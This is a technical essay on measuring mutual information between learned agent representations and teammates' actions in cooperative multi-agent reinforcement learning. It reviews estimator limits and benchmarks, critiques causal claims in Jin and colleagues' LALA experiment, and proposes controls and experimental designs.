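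According to *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019), this makes contrastive estimates stable but much too low when the true information is large and the batch is small. Larger batches raise the limit slowly and need much more computation, because the network has to score K² combinations for a batch of size K. For seven targets, a batch of 128 is enough, since its limit is well above the maximum possible information of 1.95 nats.

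*Nearest-neighbour estimators* need no training. *Estimating Mutual Information* introduced the standard one, KSG, which is named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. For each sample, KSG finds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour in the joint space of both variables, then counts how many samples lie within that distance in each variable separately. Low counts indicate high mutual information. If the variables are independent, samples that are close in one are usually far apart in the other, so the distance is large and the counts are high.

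Nearest-neighbor estimators need some adjustment when representations are continuous but actions are discrete, because many samples have exactly the same action. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) develops a version for such data. One simple approach is to find, for each sample, the k-th nearest representation with the same action, then count all the representations within that distance, whatever their actions. If almost all of them share the action, the representation is informative about it.

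Kraskov and colleagues found that their estimates were zero, apart from random fluctuations, for all the independent variables they tried. The method's weakness is that it relies on distances between samples. Multiplying one of the 16 numbers in Z by 1,000 can completely change which samples are neighbours, even though the true mutual information stays the same. Putting all the numbers on the same scale first reduces this problem but does not show which of them matter.

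### The sample-size theorem

McAllester and Stratos proved a limit on any procedure that computes a lower bound on mutual information from N samples and is correct with probability at least 99% for every distribution. If N is at least 50, the bound it computes is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 96%, however large the true mutual information is.

The reason is that different distributions can produce samples that look the same. Suppose an observer collects 1,000 messages and no two are alike. The sender might have an unlimited supply of possible messages, or just 100 million equally likely ones, in which case a sample of 1,000 would have no repeats more than 99% of the time. The entropy of 100 million equally likely messages is 18.4 nats, so a guaranteed lower bound on entropy that has to hold in both cases cannot exceed 18.4 nats. Mutual information never exceeds entropy,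 so the same limit applies to a guaranteed lower bound on mutual information. The formula gives nearly the same limit for 1,000 samples, 18.8 nats.

A stricter limit holds for methods that, like MINE, bound the Kullback–Leibler divergence using only samples of true and shuffled pairs. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) shows that a high-confidence bound of this kind from N samples cannot exceed ln N, so guaranteeing a value of I takes at least e^I samples. McAllester and Stratos found an error in Belghazi and colleagues' proof that MINE needs far fewer.

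These limits matter little for seven targets. With 1,000 samples, even the stricter limit is 6.9 nats, well above the maximum of 1.95. But the joint choice of six teammates with seven targets each can have an entropy of 11.7 nats. Guaranteeing that much mutual information under the stricter limit would take at least 117,649 (7⁶) samples. For continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, the mutual information may have no upper limit.

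The problem is worst for text, which agents built on language models often use to act. McAllester and Stratos estimated the mutual information between English sentences and their German translations at 55 bits, and between pairs of related news articles at 120 bits. By the general formula, no method could guarantee 55 bits with fewer than about 14 million pairs, or 120 bits with fewer than about 10¹⁷.

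McAllester and Stratos obtained these estimates by giving up the guarantee. They trained one model to predict a text on its own and another to predict it from its partner, and took the difference between the two cross-entropies. Each cross-entropy is an upper bound on an entropy, so the difference may be too high or too low. They also tested the method on pairs of 128-number lists with known mutual information, training each estimator on batches of 128 samples and choosing the settings that brought it closest to the true value:

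| True value (nats) | MINE | Contrastive | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

The models in the last column assumed the correct family of distributions, but an incorrect family gave almost the same results. However, these lists had a simple statistical structure, and the method depends on models that predict well.

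### Why information about the observation can be infinite

*Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) gives a short argument that I(O; Z) is infinite for typical deterministic encoders with continuous inputs, a result similar to Amjad and Geiger's. Suppose the observation O is a single number, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the encoder computes Z = tanh(O). If we divide the range of O into n equal intervals, Z determines which interval O is in, because it determines O exactly. I(O; Z) is therefore at least ln n nats, which is 6.9 nats for a thousand intervals and 13.8 for a million. Since n can be as large as we like, I(O; Z) is infinite.

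The information is finite if the encoder merges enough inputs. For example, *GILBO* (2018) points out that an encoder retains 1 bit if it keeps only the sign of a number that is equally likely to be positive or negative. The limited precision of computers also makes the information finite in practice. The same paper finds a limit of 26 bits for a number between −1 and 1 in the common 32-bit format, but this limit reflects the number format, not what the agent has learned.

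Estimates of I(O; Z) depend heavily on the method. For example, *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) reports that when an estimator sorts representations into bins wider than the spacing between their clusters, the estimate falls almost to zero. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) explains that if noise added to the representation keeps the true value finite, a fall in I(O; Z) means that the noise makes different inputs harder to tell apart.

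I(Z; A) is finite when actions are discrete, but it might not be when they are continuous movements. An encoder that receives a teammate's last two positions can compute the movement between them exactly, so I(Z; A) could be infinite even if the agent has learned only to subtract one position from the other.

### How estimators perform in benchmarks

Researchers can test estimators on artificial data whose mutual information they have set. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared seven estimators this way and found that none was best in every case.

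One of Foresti and colleagues' tests resembles measuring a teammate's target. They paired images so that the two in each pair shared information only about which of ten classes they belonged to, which limits the mutual information to ln 10, or 2.30 nats. On raw images of handwritten digits, MINE was off by 0.24 nats when the true value was 0.5 and by 0.40 nats when it was 2.3. On raw colour photographs, MINE and similar estimators failed completely. When a trained network first compressed each photograph to 16 numbers, MINE's error was at most 0.02 nats and KSG's at most 0.01.

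This is encouraging for Jin and colleagues' 2022 use of MINE, since IBORM also represents a teammate with 16 numbers and the action is also one of a few options. But an agent's encoder may not separate targets as cleanly as the image network separated classes. A small number of dimensions also doesn't guarantee a good estimate, since another nearest-neighbour method in the same test had errors equal to the true value throughout, as if it had always returned zero.

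Foresti and colleagues also tested distributions whose true mutual information was as high as 10 nats. Nearest-neighbour methods were generally more accurate than MINE and contrastive estimators on data with few dimensions, and needed much less computation. More data did not always help MINE. In one set of tests where each variable was a single number, its largest network had an average error of 1.54 nats with 500 samples and 1.50 nats with 10,000.

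Abdelaleem and colleagues found that neural estimators can handle data with many dimensions if the shared information depends on only a few hidden factors. They generated pairs of 500-number lists that shared 4 bits through ten hidden factors. The contrastive estimator, SMILE and modified versions of both recovered the true value from a few hundred samples. With 100 or 500 hidden factors, the contrastive estimate stayed far too low even with about 100,000 samples. When the ten factors carried 8 bits, SMILE greatly overestimated the information as the sample grew, while the contrastive estimate levelled off near its limit of 7 bits.

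In another test, on noisy images of digits where the true value was 3.3 bits, the same procedure estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 pairs. With fewer than about 4,000 pairs, it would probably have underestimated the information. A teammate's choice of target probably depends on few factors too, so several thousand independent recorded moments seem a sensible minimum for a neural estimator.

Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *MIST*, set a much harder test. It consisted of 2,340 datasets with only 10 to 500 samples each, up to 32 dimensions and true values from 0 to 40. They compared existing estimators with MIST, a network they had trained on 625,000 artificial datasets to output the mutual information directly. For datasets with 300 to 500 samples, the mean squared errors were:

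| Estimator | Distribution families in MIST's training | Other families |
|---|---|---|
| MINE | 120,000 | 33,000 |
| Contrastive (InfoNCE) | 32 | 50 |
| KSG | 27 | 43 |
| MIST | 0.28 | 8.8 |

MINE's errors are far larger than the range of true values, so a few very inaccurate estimates must dominate the average. MIST did best, but its error was about 30 times larger on families missing from its training data, and agents' representations may not resemble any of that data. Many of the true values were also too large for any method to guarantee from 500 samples. The test shows how badly MINE can fail on small samples, but it is weaker evidence of MINE's typical error with seven targets and plenty of data.

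### Checks on an estimate

The entropy provides the cheapest check. If an estimate of I(Z; A) exceeds H(A), it is wrong.

Another check is to shuffle the actions and retrain the estimator from scratch, which should give an estimate close to zero. Anything well above zero comes from the estimator, not the representation. When McAllester and Stratos shuffled their text pairs, the estimates fell from 120 and 55 bits to −2.4 and −2.6 bits. The shuffling should exchange actions between episodes. A teammate often keeps the same target for several steps, so shuffling within an episode would leave many pairs unchanged.

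The held-out data should consist of whole episodes. If neighbouring steps of one episode are split between the training and held-out data, the estimator can score well on the held-out steps by memorizing almost identical training steps.

Repeating the estimate with several random seeds shows how much it depends on chance in the estimator's training. Measuring how much the agents vary requires training the whole team several times. To check whether there is enough data, Abdelaleem and colleagues divide it into more and more parts and average the estimates from each part. If the average changes linearly with the number of parts, they extend the line to predict the result for unlimited data. If it follows a curve, they report that the estimate failed.

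Comparing estimators can reveal other errors. If MINE's estimate is clearly below the classifier bound on the same held-out data, the scoring network has missed information. Researchers can also estimate I(O; A), which by the data processing inequality is at least as large as I(Z; A). If the estimate of I(O; A) is the smaller of the two, at least one estimate is wrong. Song and Ermon found such an error in one of their tests on images of digits, where MINE's estimate changed when they added a redundant copy of the data, although it should have stayed the same.

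Finally, the samples should come from the agents' current policies. Algorithms like IBORM train on a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience that includes actions by older versions of the policies. Estimating from this buffer can give too low a value. Suppose Z now determines which of two equally likely targets a teammate chooses, but half of the buffer dates from when the teammate chose at random. The true value is 1 bit, but the estimate from the buffer is only 0.19 bits.

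The result can also be too high. If a teammate always went left early in training and always goes right now, the true mutual information is zero. In a buffer with equal numbers of old and new steps, the action has an entropy of 1 bit. If the agents' positions have also changed during training, the representation may reveal whether a step is old or new, and therefore which action the teammate took. The estimate could then be as high as 1 bit, even though Z gave no information about the action under either policy. Recording new episodes with all the agents' networks frozen avoids both errors.

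## How the measure moved with task reward in the original experiment

Jin and colleagues ran the 2022 experiment to test a new training method, and measured mutual information to explain why it worked. The method, LALA (Learning to Advise and Learning from Advice), adds two networks to IBORM. An advisor proposes better choices of target, and a discriminator lets the agents learn from those proposals. LALA uses both networks only during training. Afterwards, each agent chooses its targets with its own decision network.

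A three-page conference version of *Learning to Advise and Learning from Advice in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives the same success rates, but the analysis of mutual information and the claim about mutual understanding appear only in the longer paper.

### The advisor and the discriminator

The advisor takes as input a record of the agents' decisions over an episode, where each decision is a probability for each target. It is a graph neural network, which computes an output for each point of a graph from that point and its neighbours. Each point is one agent at one step, and links connect different agents at the same step and the same agent at adjacent steps. The advisor outputs advice, which is a revised set of target probabilities for every agent at every step. Because the record covers the whole episode, the advice for one step can depend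 on later steps.

If two agents draw their targets independently, the probability that they draw the same one is the sum, over all targets, of the product of their probabilities of drawing that target. The advisor's loss increases with this sum when it is computed for two agents at the same step, and decreases with it when it is computed for one agent at two adjacent steps. Training therefore pushes the advisor to give different agents different targets and to let each agent keep its current target.

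Another term in the loss determines which agent's advice can change when two agents prefer the same target. Suppose both prefer target 4, one with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.5. The loss ties the advice for the more confident agent to that agent's own decision. The advice for the other agent isn't tied to its decision, so it can move to another target.

The discriminator receives a set of situations, each paired with an action, and learns to classify whether the actions came from an agent or from the advisor. Each agent's loss has an extra term that falls when the discriminator wrongly classifies the agent's actions as the advisor's. The agents also continue to learn from the reward. In the full method, the advisor learns from the discriminator's output too, a step Jin and colleagues call boosting.

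### Success rates with seven and ten agents

Jin and colleagues trained teams of seven to ten agents, with as many targets as agents, on a field of 15 by 15 metres. Each episode lasted at most 30 steps. They trained each method for 20,000 episodes from each of three random seeds, then tested it on 1,000 episodes. The penalty for a conflict was 45 times the penalty for a step, so a single conflict lowered the reward more than the time penalty for a whole episode did, and the reward depended heavily on how often conflicts occurred.

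The experiment compared five methods. All of them use IBORM's network and loss, and they differ only in the advice. The success rates, averaged over the three seeds, were:

| Method | How agents learn from advice | 7 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| LALA | Discriminator judges sets of decisions; advisor boosted | 93.0% | 75.7% |
| LALA-NB | As LALA, but without boosting | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| LALA-SA | Discriminator judges one decision at a time; advisor boosted | 88.8% | 44.9% |
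| KDA (distillation) | Agents copy the advice directly | 91.3% | 0.0% |
| No-Advice | No advice (IBORM alone) | 87.4% | 1.5% |

Advice helped a little with seven agents. With ten, IBORM almost always failed without advice, while LALA succeeded in three out of four episodes. Copying the advice directly was the second-best method with seven agents but failed completely with ten. The table gives only averages, so an average of 52.0% could come from three similar teams or from two good teams and one that never succeeded.

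Jin and colleagues also measured navigation time, the time until the last target has an agent on it, as a fraction of the maximum. LALA's was 0.382 with seven agents and 0.516 with ten, compared with 0.414 and 0.990 for No-Advice. A failed episode counts as the maximum, so the ten-agent figures largely reflect the success rates.

### From advice to understanding to cooperation

Jin and colleagues used MINE to estimate the mutual information between z, the representation of a teammate, and the teammate's true action. The estimate rose during training. They write that, "in general", its changes were "positively correlated" with changes in the average episode reward, but they give no correlation coefficient. They also report that LALA's estimates were higher than No-Advice's "by a large margin".

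From these curves they draw a causal chain:

1. Advice increases the information in z about teammates' actions.
2. This increase is an increase in the agents' mutual understanding.
3. Better mutual understanding improves cooperation.

The rise during training is weak evidence for any of this because IBORM's loss directly rewards the measured quantity. The estimate should therefore rise under all five methods, even in a team that never learns to cooperate.

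The gap between LALA and No-Advice is better evidence, because the two methods share that loss. The advice must have caused the gap, unless it arose by chance across three seeds. But the advice changes the teammate's behavior as well as the network that observes it, and the change in behavior may make the teammate's actions easier to decode.

Steadier choices could be one cause. The advisor's loss discourages switching, and a teammate that keeps its target for longer is easier to forecast from its last choice. But the time indices in the loss suggest that the curves measure recognition of a move the teammate has already made, in which case steadiness matters much less than it would for forecasting the next choice.

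Recognition has a different weakness, because its ceiling, H(A), can rise with the reward. When a team of seven has no conflicts, exactly one agent heads for each target at each step, so the choices pooled over the agents are spread evenly and H(A) is at its maximum, 1.95 nats. If an early version of the policy instead picks target 1 in 70% of cases, wherever the targets are, and each of the others in 5%, the agents clash constantly and H(A) is only 1.15 nats. An encoder that recognized every choice would then score 1.15 nats early in training and 1.95 nats later without having improved. Conflicts don't always lower H(A), however. If all the agents head for the target nearest the centre of the field, they clash, but H(A) stays at its maximum because the placements are random and each numbered target is the central one equally often. Jin and colleagues don't report the values of H(A) during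 training, which would show whether the ceiling moved.

As earlier sections explained, the information in z may not amount to understanding, because the agent may never use it and because recognizing a move takes little more than geometry. Agents that share one policy have equal information about each other on average, whatever they have learned, so the word "mutual" adds nothing here. A shared policy also makes teammates unusually easy to model, since each responds to a situation as the agent would. The experiment doesn't test whether the encoder would do as well with a teammate that followed a different policy.

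As for the last step, advice could improve cooperation and raise the information without one leading to the other. The discriminator pushes agents towards choices that avoid conflicts. In IBORM, everything the decision network receives about teammates passes through z, so z must contain something that helps agents avoid conflicts. This might be only the teammates' positions. An agent can avoid many conflicts by picking a target with no teammate near it, without representing anyone's choice. z would still be informative about choices, because agents tend to choose nearby targets. The 2021 result that too large a bonus for mutual information lowered the reward also counts against a simple version of the claim.

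KDA with ten agents could have been revealing, because its loss had the same information terms but it never succeeded. If its mutual information was also high, information about teammates' choices was not enough for cooperation. Jin and colleagues discuss only the contrast between LALA and No-Advice. They report that No-Advice earned the lowest average reward of the five methods, although KDA's success rate with ten agents was even lower. So reward, which they compared with the information curves, does not perfectly track success.

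The paper makes a second causal claim, based on timing. With or without boosting, the advisor's coordination loss, which measures conflicts and switching in the advice, levelled off earlier in training than the team's reward. Jin and colleagues infer that better advice caused better cooperation, with a delay while the agents learned from it. The order fits this account, but it would be likely even if the account were wrong, because the advisor trains directly on this loss, with a learning rate ten times that of the agents, while the reward can level off only once the agents have learned to navigate.

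The experimenters got firmer evidence by changing the advisor itself. With one layer instead of two, its advice coordinated the agents' decisions less well and the team earned less reward. Because they changed the depth deliberately, the result supports a causal link from advice to cooperation. It doesn't show that mutual information accounts for the link, because they don't report mutual information for the different depths.

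### Two curves that rise together

There is a more general problem with comparing two curves from the same training run. Here is an invented example, with seven checkpoints from one run:

| Checkpoint | Information (nats) | Reward | Change in information | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −30 | | |
| 2 | 0.5 | −26 | +0.3 | +4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −24 | +0.1 | +2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −18 | +0.2 | +6 |
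| 5 | 1.1 | −16 | +0.3 | +2 |
| 6 | 1.2 | −12 | +0.1 | +4 |
| 7 | 1.4 | −6 | +0.2 | +6 |

Information and reward have a correlation of 0.98, but only because both rose during training. The correlation between their changes in each interval is exactly zero, and reward rose no more in the intervals where information rose most than in those where it rose least. Almost anything else that grows during training, such as the size of the network's weights, could correlate with reward just as well, so the 0.98 is not strong evidence of a link.

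Statisticians have known about this for a century. In *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, Yule (1926) compared the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate, for each year from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.9512. By the usual test, the odds against such a value arising by chance were many millions to one. But the test assumes that each year is an independent observation, and each year's figure was close to the previous year's.

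Yule explained the effect with two regular waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Over a full cycle, their correlation is zero. Over a very short stretch, each wave is nearly a straight line, so the correlation is almost always close to 1 or −1. A learning curve that climbs once and then flattens is similar to one of these short stretches. Recording more checkpoints from the same run doesn't help much, because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly identical.

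Neuroscientists face the same difficulty when they look for traces of learning in the brain. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* examines the search for neurons that encode the value an animal has learned to place on an action. Signals that drift at random can pass the standard test for such neurons because they, like the learned value, change slowly from trial to trial, and they pass more often the more they drift.

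### A rise with no partner present

Mutual information can also rise with reward when an agent has no partner to understand. Reid, Hafez and Nazeri (2025), in *Mutual Information Tracks Policy Coherence in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single simulated robot arm to reach targets. They measured I(S; A), the mutual information between the state, divided into 1,000 cells, and the arm's own action, divided into 343. I(S; A) rose from 0.84 to 2.83 bits over 200,000 training steps, while reward improved from −0.22 to about −0.08 and the average episode shortened from about 450 steps to about 4.

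This quantity uses the state and the agent's own action, whereas Jin and colleagues used a learned representation and other agents' actions. But the reason it rises with training could apply to their measure too. An untrained policy acts almost at random, so knowing the state helps little in predicting the action, while a trained policy picks particular actions in particular states. In a team where every member learns, each agent's teammates also change in this way. Their actions come to depend more on where the agents and targets are, so anything that represents those positions becomes more informative about their actions.

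In Reid and colleagues' experiment too, reward levelled off after about 75,000 steps, when I(S; A) was about 2.5 bits, but I(S; A) kept rising. Part of this later rise may come from the way the information was estimated. Each estimate pools all the data since training began, so at step 150,000 half of the data still dates from the first 75,000 steps. The estimate could keep rising long after the policy had stopped changing. Chance pairings probably account for some of the starting value of 0.84 bits, because it rests on 5,000 steps, which is few for so many combinations of state and action. These figures come from one of four runs, though Reid and colleagues say that the others showed the same pattern.

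The direction of the change also depended on which information Reid and colleagues measured. The information that the state and action together give about the next state peaked at 3.46 bits and ended at 1.93, although the arm had become much better at its task. They interpret this as a shift from exploring many movements to repeating a few efficient ones. A researcher who can choose among several information measures can often find one that correlates with reward.

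High mutual information doesn't guarantee good performance, either. *Experimental design for MRI by greedy policy search* (2020) measures the same quantity, the mutual information between state and action, for policies that choose an MRI scanner's next measurement. It describes a useless policy that deterministically picks a different measurement for each of 128 images. The policy's mutual information is ln 128, or 4.85 nats, the highest possible value in that setting.

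Tessera and colleagues found the reverse in their game of mutual prediction. In teams that scored well through conventions, the agents' actions shared little information with their observations or their networks' memory. When two of the partners instead followed fixed cycles from the start of training, both kinds of information were much higher. These results, from ten seeds with confidence intervals, suggest that information need not rise with reward unless the task rewards using it.

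### Designs that would test the link

The simplest way to remove the shared trend is to compare many teams at the same point in training. Researchers could train 30 teams with the same method from different seeds, stop each at episode 10,000, and check whether the teams with higher mutual information also earn more reward. Differences in training time then couldn't produce a correlation. The method has to be the same because mixing LALA and No-Advice teams would produce a correlation if advice raised mutual information and reward separately.

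Three seeds are far too few to show whether information and reward are correlated. If the two are unrelated and normally distributed, three teams will show a correlation stronger than 0.9, positive or negative, about 29% of the time. With 30 teams, chance would produce a correlation stronger than 0.36, of either sign, only 5% of the time.

But some seeds learn faster than others, and a fast team may be ahead on every measure. A stricter version would compare teams with similar rewards at episode 5,000 to see whether those with more mutual information gain more reward by episode 10,000. This would at least test whether higher mutual information comes before improvement in reward.

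Within a single run, researchers can correlate changes in the measure and the reward instead of their levels, as in the last two columns of the invented table. This removes a steady trend, but differences between noisy estimates are noisier than the estimates themselves. A real effect that takes thousands of episodes to appear would also not show up when both changes are measured over the same interval. And two learning curves that are both steep at first and flat later will have correlated changes, whatever the reason for their shape.

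Researchers could check this by correlating the information curve from one seed with the reward curve from another, since neither can have influenced the other. If these mismatched pairs correlate as strongly as pairs from the same seed, the correlation reflects only the usual shape of a learning curve. Three seeds give six mismatched pairs, and 30 give 870. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* uses a similar check to guard against slow drift in its recordings. It tests whether neural activity is related to the side on which a stimulus appears by comparing the real result with results from artificially generated sessions.

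Exchanging recordings between LALA and No-Advice teams could show whether LALA produces better encoders or teammates that are easier to read. IBORM's encoder receives only the positions of the targets and of one teammate, so each team's encoder can process the other team's recordings. If both encoders extract more information from the LALA recordings, LALA's teammates are easier to read. If LALA's encoder extracts more from both sets of recordings, it is the better encoder. Both effects may be present, and encoders may do best on the kind of behaviour they trained on, so researchers would need to compare all four combinations of encoder and recording.

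Fixing the partners' policies in advance also prevents the partners from learning to be more readable. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained one agent at a time to cook with such partners. They gave each partner its own speed for preparing ingredients and its own speed for serving soup. The agent learned only from the reward, with no loss term for representing its partner or increasing the mutual information.

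The experiment also varied how agents trained. Some met many partners and could decide which job the partner did, some met many partners without this control, and some trained with a single partner. Tests then measured how well the partner's speeds could be read from the agent's memory, across five kitchen layouts and 46 partners, with 20 seeds for each combination. The speeds were easiest to read in agents that had met many partners and could assign the jobs. These agents also earned more reward than those trained with one partner.

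Even in this design, the partner's behaviour can still affect the measurement in one way. An agent that assigns the jobs can have its partner do both and see how fast it is at each, while an agent without this control sees only what the partner happens to do. Part of the measured difference between these agents may therefore come from what they were able to observe. Feeding every agent's network the same observations from one recorded set of episodes would remove this effect.

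## What limits the information available about another agent's action

The mutual information between an agent's representation and a teammate's action depends on both agents. If the teammate picks its targets at random, no encoder can predict its choices. High mutual information may mean only that both agents respond to the same situation.

### How a teammate's randomness limits a forecast

Suppose agent i has to forecast the action A that a teammate is about to take in state S. Agent i's encoder computes Z from an observation of S, and the teammate draws its action from a policy that depends only on S. The data processing inequality then gives

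I(Z; A) ≤ I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

No encoder can reduce the last term, because the teammate has not yet made its random draw.

Take a teammate with seven targets. In each state it has a favourite, which it picks with probability p, and otherwise it picks evenly among the other six. Each target is the favourite equally often, so H(A) is ln 7, or 1.95 nats, whatever the value of p. The remaining uncertainty is

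H(A | S) = p ln(1 / p) + (1 − p) ln(6 / (1 − p))

| Probability of the favourite | Uncertainty left for someone who knows the state (nats) | Ceiling on I(Z; A) (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/7 | 1.95 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.59 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 1.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 1.87 |

An encoder that always identifies the favourite reaches the ceiling, because the teammate's choice depends on the state only through the favourite. If we freeze this encoder, the observer learns nothing more, but the mutual information still rises fivefold, from 0.36 to 1.87 nats, as the teammate keeps learning and p climbs from 0.5 to 0.99.

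LALA's agents probably became less random in a similar way. In Jin and colleagues' training algorithm, an agent picks each target with a probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the target's Q-value. If six targets have equal Q-values and the favourite's is 1 point higher, the agent picks the favourite with probability 0.31, and the ceiling is only 0.09 nats. If the gap grows to 3 points, which is the penalty for one conflict on their field, the probability is 0.77 and the ceiling is 0.99 nats. After training, agents take the target with the highest Q-value, which would raise the ceiling to 1.95 nats. With a 3-point gap, the same frozen networks could thus give about twice as much mutual information in test mode as in training mode.

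This argument is much weaker for recognition, where the encoder has already seen the move. When Jin and colleagues introduced the information bottleneck in 2021, they described a chain from the action to the observation to the representation. In that order, the teammate's randomness has already affected the positions when the encoder observes them. If a teammate picks among seven targets at random, an encoder cannot forecast the choice, but one that sees where the teammate went can recognise it and reach the full 1.95 nats.

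Predictability still helps recognition when a move is ambiguous. If two targets lie in the same direction, a random teammate's move leaves two equally likely choices, or 0.69 nats of uncertainty. If one of the two is the teammate's favourite and p is 0.9, only 0.09 nats remain. The curves in the 2022 paper probably measure recognition, so growing predictability can explain at most a small part of their rise, unless such ambiguous moves were common.

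### When both agents respond to the same situation

Two drivers on opposite sides of a junction brake at the same moment because the traffic lights have turned red. The lights are a *common cause*, so the drivers' actions share information even if neither driver has noticed the other.

In cooperative navigation, the common cause is the layout of agents and targets. If Z depends on S alone and the teammate acts independently of Z given S, then

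I(Z; A | S) = H(A | S) − H(A | S, Z) = 0

The encoder that always identified the favourite had up to 1.87 nats about the teammate's choice, and none of it went beyond the state.

The same holds for the agents' actions. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *A Variational Approach to Mutual Information-Based Coordination for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if agents act at the same moment and nothing but the state links their choices, the mutual information between their actions given the state is always zero. Harder, Polani and Nehaniv (2010), in *Two Agents Acting as One*, had called this conditional quantity "intrinsic coordination", to distinguish it from plain coordination, I(A_1; A_2). For agents that decide independently, they showed that plain coordination has a ceiling of its own:

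I(A_1; A_2) ≤ min{ I(S; A_1), I(S; A_2) }

Neither agent's action can reveal more about the other's than it reveals about the state they share.

A measure that ignores the common cause can wrongly classify the two drivers as a team. *Emergent cooperation through mutual information maximization* (Cuervo and Alzate, 2020) defines a cooperation index as the correlation between agents' actions multiplied by the performance of the whole system. The index doesn't condition on the state, so drivers who obey the same lights would score highly if traffic flowed well. It is also zero for any team whose members' actions are independent, however well the team performs, and this would include a team with fixed roles.

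Conditioning on the state removes it as a common cause of the agents' actions. The dependence that remains is intrinsic coordination, and a team can coordinate perfectly without it. Harder and colleagues placed two agents on a small grid, where they had to occupy two adjacent cells in the centre without blocking each other. They compared a shared controller, which chose both moves together, with two independent controllers, and varied how much information about the state the controllers could use. With little information, the shared controller did better, and on grids one cell wide it synchronised the agents' moves completely. With enough information to act optimally, intrinsic coordination almost vanished and the independent controllers did just as well, because each agent could work out its best move from the positions.

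A positive I(A_1; A_2 | S) does not prove modelling either, because S may leave out something the agents share. Kim and colleagues feed the same random number to every agent's policy, which makes the actions dependent even when the state is known. For example, if two agents see the same fair coin flip and both go left on heads and right on tails, I(A_1; A_2 | S) is 1 bit, yet neither represents anything about the other. In *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv avoid this in their theoretical model by collecting everything the agents have in common, including past experience, in one variable C, so that the actions are independent given C by construction. In a real experiment, researchers have to find out what belongs in C, which could include a shared random seed, a step counter or a message.

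### Whether a forecast from the state is a model of the teammate

An agent that predicts its teammate's action from the state S alone has no information about that action beyond what S contains, but some would still say that it models the teammate. The state contains everyone's positions, but predicting an action from them requires something like the teammate's decision rule, which the encoder must have learned in training. Mutual information conditioned on S does not measure this ability, because anything that could in principle be computed from S adds no information once S is known. By the same standard, a strong chess program's evaluation adds no information to the position. People also predict one another largely from circumstances. For example, a pedestrian crossing at a green light expects the cars to wait.

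The argument against calling this understanding is that the forecast would be the same for any teammate. Z is a function of S, so it would not change if a new teammate followed a different policy from the same position. Z may not even involve a calculation about the teammate. In a team with one shared policy, an encoder might encode only that target 4 is near the middle of the field, because this matters for the agent's own choice. That would also carry information about the teammate's choice, because the teammate's network uses the same fact.

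The first answer seems better for a team whose members never change. A learned rule that predicts the teammate's choice from positions contains everything there is to know about the teammate before it acts, so it seems fair to call the rule a model. But I(Z; A) cannot distinguish such a rule from a mere map of the targets. An agent that meets unfamiliar partners needs more than a fixed rule, because it has to find out which partner it is facing.

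### Information beyond the state

Suppose that the state favours left or right equally often, and that a partner is equally likely to be a follower, which goes the favoured way, or a contrarian, which goes the other way:

| State favours | Partner's type | Partner's action |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Follower | Left |
| Left | Contrarian | Right |
| Right | Follower | Right |
| Right | Contrarian | Left |

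Here S describes the layout and leaves out the partner's type. To someone who knows only the layout, the partner's two possible actions are equally likely, so H(A | S) is 1 bit. An agent that has watched the partner's earlier moves and remembers its type, T, can determine the action, so I(T; A | S) is 1 bit. An agent whose memory of the type is right only 80% of the time has 0.278 bits of information about the action beyond what S provides.

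The earlier ceiling, I(S; A), is zero in this example. An agent with memory can exceed it because its representation depends on past states as well as the current one. If Z contained only the type T, ordinary mutual information would also fail to detect the memory, because followers and contrarians each go left half the time, which makes I(T; A) zero.

The agents that Mon-Williams and colleagues trained in simulated kitchens had a memory of this kind. At the start of an episode, probes trained on an agent's memory predicted its partner's speeds no better than probes trained on random numbers. Their accuracy rose as the episode went on, so the information must have come from the interaction. But some of it may also have been visible in the agent's current view of the kitchen, since a slow server probably leaves more finished soup waiting. The probes' only input was the memory, so their accuracy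 doesn't show how much the memory added to the current view.

### Controls

The simplest control is to divide I(Z; A) by its ceiling. Researchers can usually calculate the ceiling for a forecast without an estimator such as MINE, because they have the teammate's policy network. The network gives a probability for every action, and the average entropy of these outputs over many recorded moments is the randomness that nobody could have forecast. Researchers estimate H(A) by counting actions, then subtract this average to get the ceiling. If an encoder's information rises from 0.18 to 0.72 nats while the ceiling rises from 0.36 to 1.44, the encoder is at half the ceiling both times. The ratio is unreliable when the ceiling is near zero, and it doesn't correct for a common cause.

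To deal with a common cause, researchers can condition on the state. *Conditional probing* (2021) offers a practical method that trains two classifiers. One receives a baseline, here the state, with zeros in place of the representation, and the other receives the state and the representation. Because both receive the state, the difference between their cross-entropies on held-out episodes measures only what the representation adds to it. If the cross-entropies are 0.60 and 0.45 nats, the representation adds 0.15 nats.

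The method measures usable information, though, which can be positive even when I(Z; A | S) is zero. A simple classifier may be unable to work out the teammate's favourite from raw positions but able to read it from Z, because the encoder has already computed it. The 0.15 nats would then reflect the encoder's computation, which may be a welcome result for anyone who considers a forecast from the state to be a model of the teammate. Comparing small and large classifiers helps to show whether Z adds information or only makes the state's information easier to use, because a large classifier should be able to do the computation itself.

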